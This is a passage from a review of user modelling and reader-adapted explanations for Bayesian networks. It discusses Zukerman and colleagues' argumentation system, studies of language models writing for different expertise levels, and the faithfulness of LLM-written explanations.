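Zukerman, McConachy and Korb (1998), in *Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis*, present a much more ambitious user model. Their program keeps a *normative model*, which contains the developers' best understanding of a subject, and a *user model*, which contains what the reader presumably believes about it. Each has its own Bayesian network. The program looks for an argument that brings the probability of a conclusion into a chosen range in both networks, so that the argument is sound and persuasive.

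In their main example, the program argues that a large asteroid rich in the metal iridium struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. It proceeds as follows:

1. It collects propositions related to the conclusion and to the conversation so far, which has mentioned the extinction of the dinosaurs.
2. It connects them into an argument and calculates the argument's effect twice, once in each network.
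3. If the effect is too weak in either network, it searches for more support and tries again.
4. Once the argument works in both, it removes the parts that the argument can do without.

In the first round, the reader believes only one of the possible premises, that iridium was deposited widely at about that time. This is not enough. In the next round, the program adds evidence that the Earth suddenly became much cooler, which an impact could explain, and the argument succeeds.

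Zukerman and colleagues tried the arguments on 32 people and adjusted them to each person's answers to preliminary questions. Anyone who already believed in the sudden cooling, for instance, got no argument for it. Of those who had no opinion or a mistaken one about the asteroid, 58% moved to the correct belief. But the only statistically significant change was in the belief that asteroids contain a lot of iridium, a fact that the program had taken from an encyclopaedia and that readers can accept without following any reasoning.

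A later version of the program lets users question an argument, exclude a premise or ask what would happen if something else were true. *Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System*, by Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues, uses a fictional murder as an example. Poochie's ladder was outside the victim's window, and according to the normative model only Poochie could have used it, so Poochie was probably there. If the reader suspects that someone else could have used the ladder, the argument is strong in the normative network but only moderately convincing in the network that models the reader. Comparing the two helps to locate the premise that needs more support, which a scale from novice to expert could not do.

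Sometimes no argument works in both networks. The program then adds premises that only the normative model supports, and if the user doesn't question them, it records them as the user's beliefs. This is risky because people often don't question what they have misunderstood, as with arrows and colours. A reader who skipped or misread a premise would then get later arguments that depend on it.

Sixteen current and former members of the researchers' own department tested this version. Their average belief in the suspect's guilt fell from 41% after the first argument to 36% after they had explored it, but the change was not statistically significant. Even a significant change would have shown that the argument had persuaded them, not that they had understood it.

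The user model also covers only beliefs about the murder. When one user asked what would follow if there were an even chance that the suspect Itchy had been outside the window, the program wrote that Itchy "maybe was outside" and "possibly had no opportunity" to commit the murder. It based these words on Elsaesser's scale, but the user model does not record whether the reader knows that scale. This may be why Lacave and Díez described the program but still concluded that no method for Bayesian networks took account of what its users knew.

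### Language models that write for a stated reader

Older programs fill in templates, so someone has to write a template for every kind of reader. A language model can produce a version for a nurse, a statistician or a ten-year-old on request. This makes adaptation much less work, provided that the text suits the reader and still describes the network accurately.

*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such texts suit their readers. GPT-4 wrote answers for people with an elementary, high school or graduate education to questions such as why leaves change colour. People who didn't know the intended level then judged which level each answer was for. They chose the intended level for about 50% of GPT-4's answers and 79% of the answers the researchers had picked from websites. Guessing would have given about 33%. Most of GPT-4's answers seemed to be for high school readers,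 whatever the intended level. The model dated from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model wrote five versions of its answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers ranging from college students to senior researchers. The best model increased the jargon at every step for 46% of the questions, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. The upper levels were particularly hard to tell apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the jargon between the two highest levels for only 55% of the questions.

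Newer models may do better than these, but the measure of jargon would still be a problem. It counts words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words, so it can't detect a familiar word with a technical meaning, such as "level" in the three-level table. A text that uses such words could score as simple and still mislead its reader.

Panigrahi and August also let 16 people, mostly from universities, move a slider between the five versions. Thirteen liked having the choice. One said that an ordinary chatbot had misjudged how much they understood, and that the slider was a quick way to correct this. People reading about an unfamiliar subject can usually tell when a text is too difficult for them, so the slider should help. They are less likely to notice when they have misunderstood a text that they find easy to read.

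### Keeping the rewritten text true to the model

Most evidence on whether these texts are faithful comes from SHAP and similar methods, not from Bayesian networks. In *NEURON* (2026), a language model turned SHAP results into clinical reports. Over 30 runs, the reports covered factors that made up about 94% of the total SHAP weight. They therefore left out little of importance, but this figure alone doesn't show that they described each factor's effect correctly.

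*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises two earlier projects with encouraging results. Zytek and colleagues had one language model write explanations and another grade them, and the explanations scored particularly well on accuracy and completeness. Martens and colleagues found that readers tended to do much better on tests of their understanding of a model's reasoning when they got a story instead of the raw SHAP output.

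*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations written by language models for seven kinds of chart. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and people with less experience of such charts gained more. This fits with *ContextualSHAP*, which found that experts preferred short interpretations. But perceived understanding is weak evidence here, because language models write fluently whether or not the content is right. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which people found explanations without real content as satisfying as useful ones. It also reports that language models are worse at checking numbers than at judging general quality, so a second model checking the explanation may not catch a wrong probability.

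Wrong probabilities are a particular danger when readers ask follow-up questions. A patient who reads about the positive X-ray may ask what a negative result would have meant. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models update probabilities poorly when they have to answer immediately. With reasoning turned on, modern models came close to the exact answer in one of the two tests and improved substantially in the other. When a Bayesian network is available, there is little reason to rely on the language model for the calculation, since the program can have the network calculate the 0.15% and use the language model only for the wording.

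Nyberg and colleagues see language models as the natural next step for written explanations, but warn that developers must validate the texts to avoid misrepresenting the network's inferences. In the line about the missing long bone fracture, for example, a language model might reasonably replace "partially supports the increased risk" with "makes a severe injury somewhat more likely", which is clearer but may be false.

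### Whether adaptation makes the statement unnecessary

A list of required knowledge may still be useful even if a program can write for each reader and avoid terms they don't know. Developers have made similar promises before. Hennessy and colleagues report a 1997 claim that text explanations would let people use a Bayesian network without knowing anything about such networks. They also describe a text-based method from 2015 whose readers would need a lot of domain knowledge and even some knowledge of how Bayesian networks work.

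The long bone fracture example shows why the required knowledge must be stated even when an explanation is adapted to the reader. A language model needs the definition of "partially supports" to rewrite it correctly, just as a doctor needs it to understand the label, and the table doesn't supply it. If Kyrimi and colleagues hadn't published the definition, the rewrite would be a guess, and it would probably sound more convincing than the original label. Similarly, a dynamic user model can't check whether a reader knows the required concepts unless someone has listed them.

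Adapted explanations also reach people they weren't written for. A doctor may print the version for doctors and give it to a patient, or a lawyer may submit it to a court. Even if everyone gets the right version, people with different versions may have trouble discussing the explanation. For example, the doctor's version could call the effect of the X-ray strong and the patient's could call it slight, only because the two versions measure the change differently.

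Adaptation can still make the statement much less of a burden for readers. Someone who can ask an assistant what "support" means doesn't need a page of definitions next to every table. The developer would write the definitions once, and the assistant would supply each one when a reader asked for it. The assistant should also volunteer explanations of terms that readers are likely to misread without noticing, such as "26% INCREASE". Developers can identify these terms by giving readers check questions.
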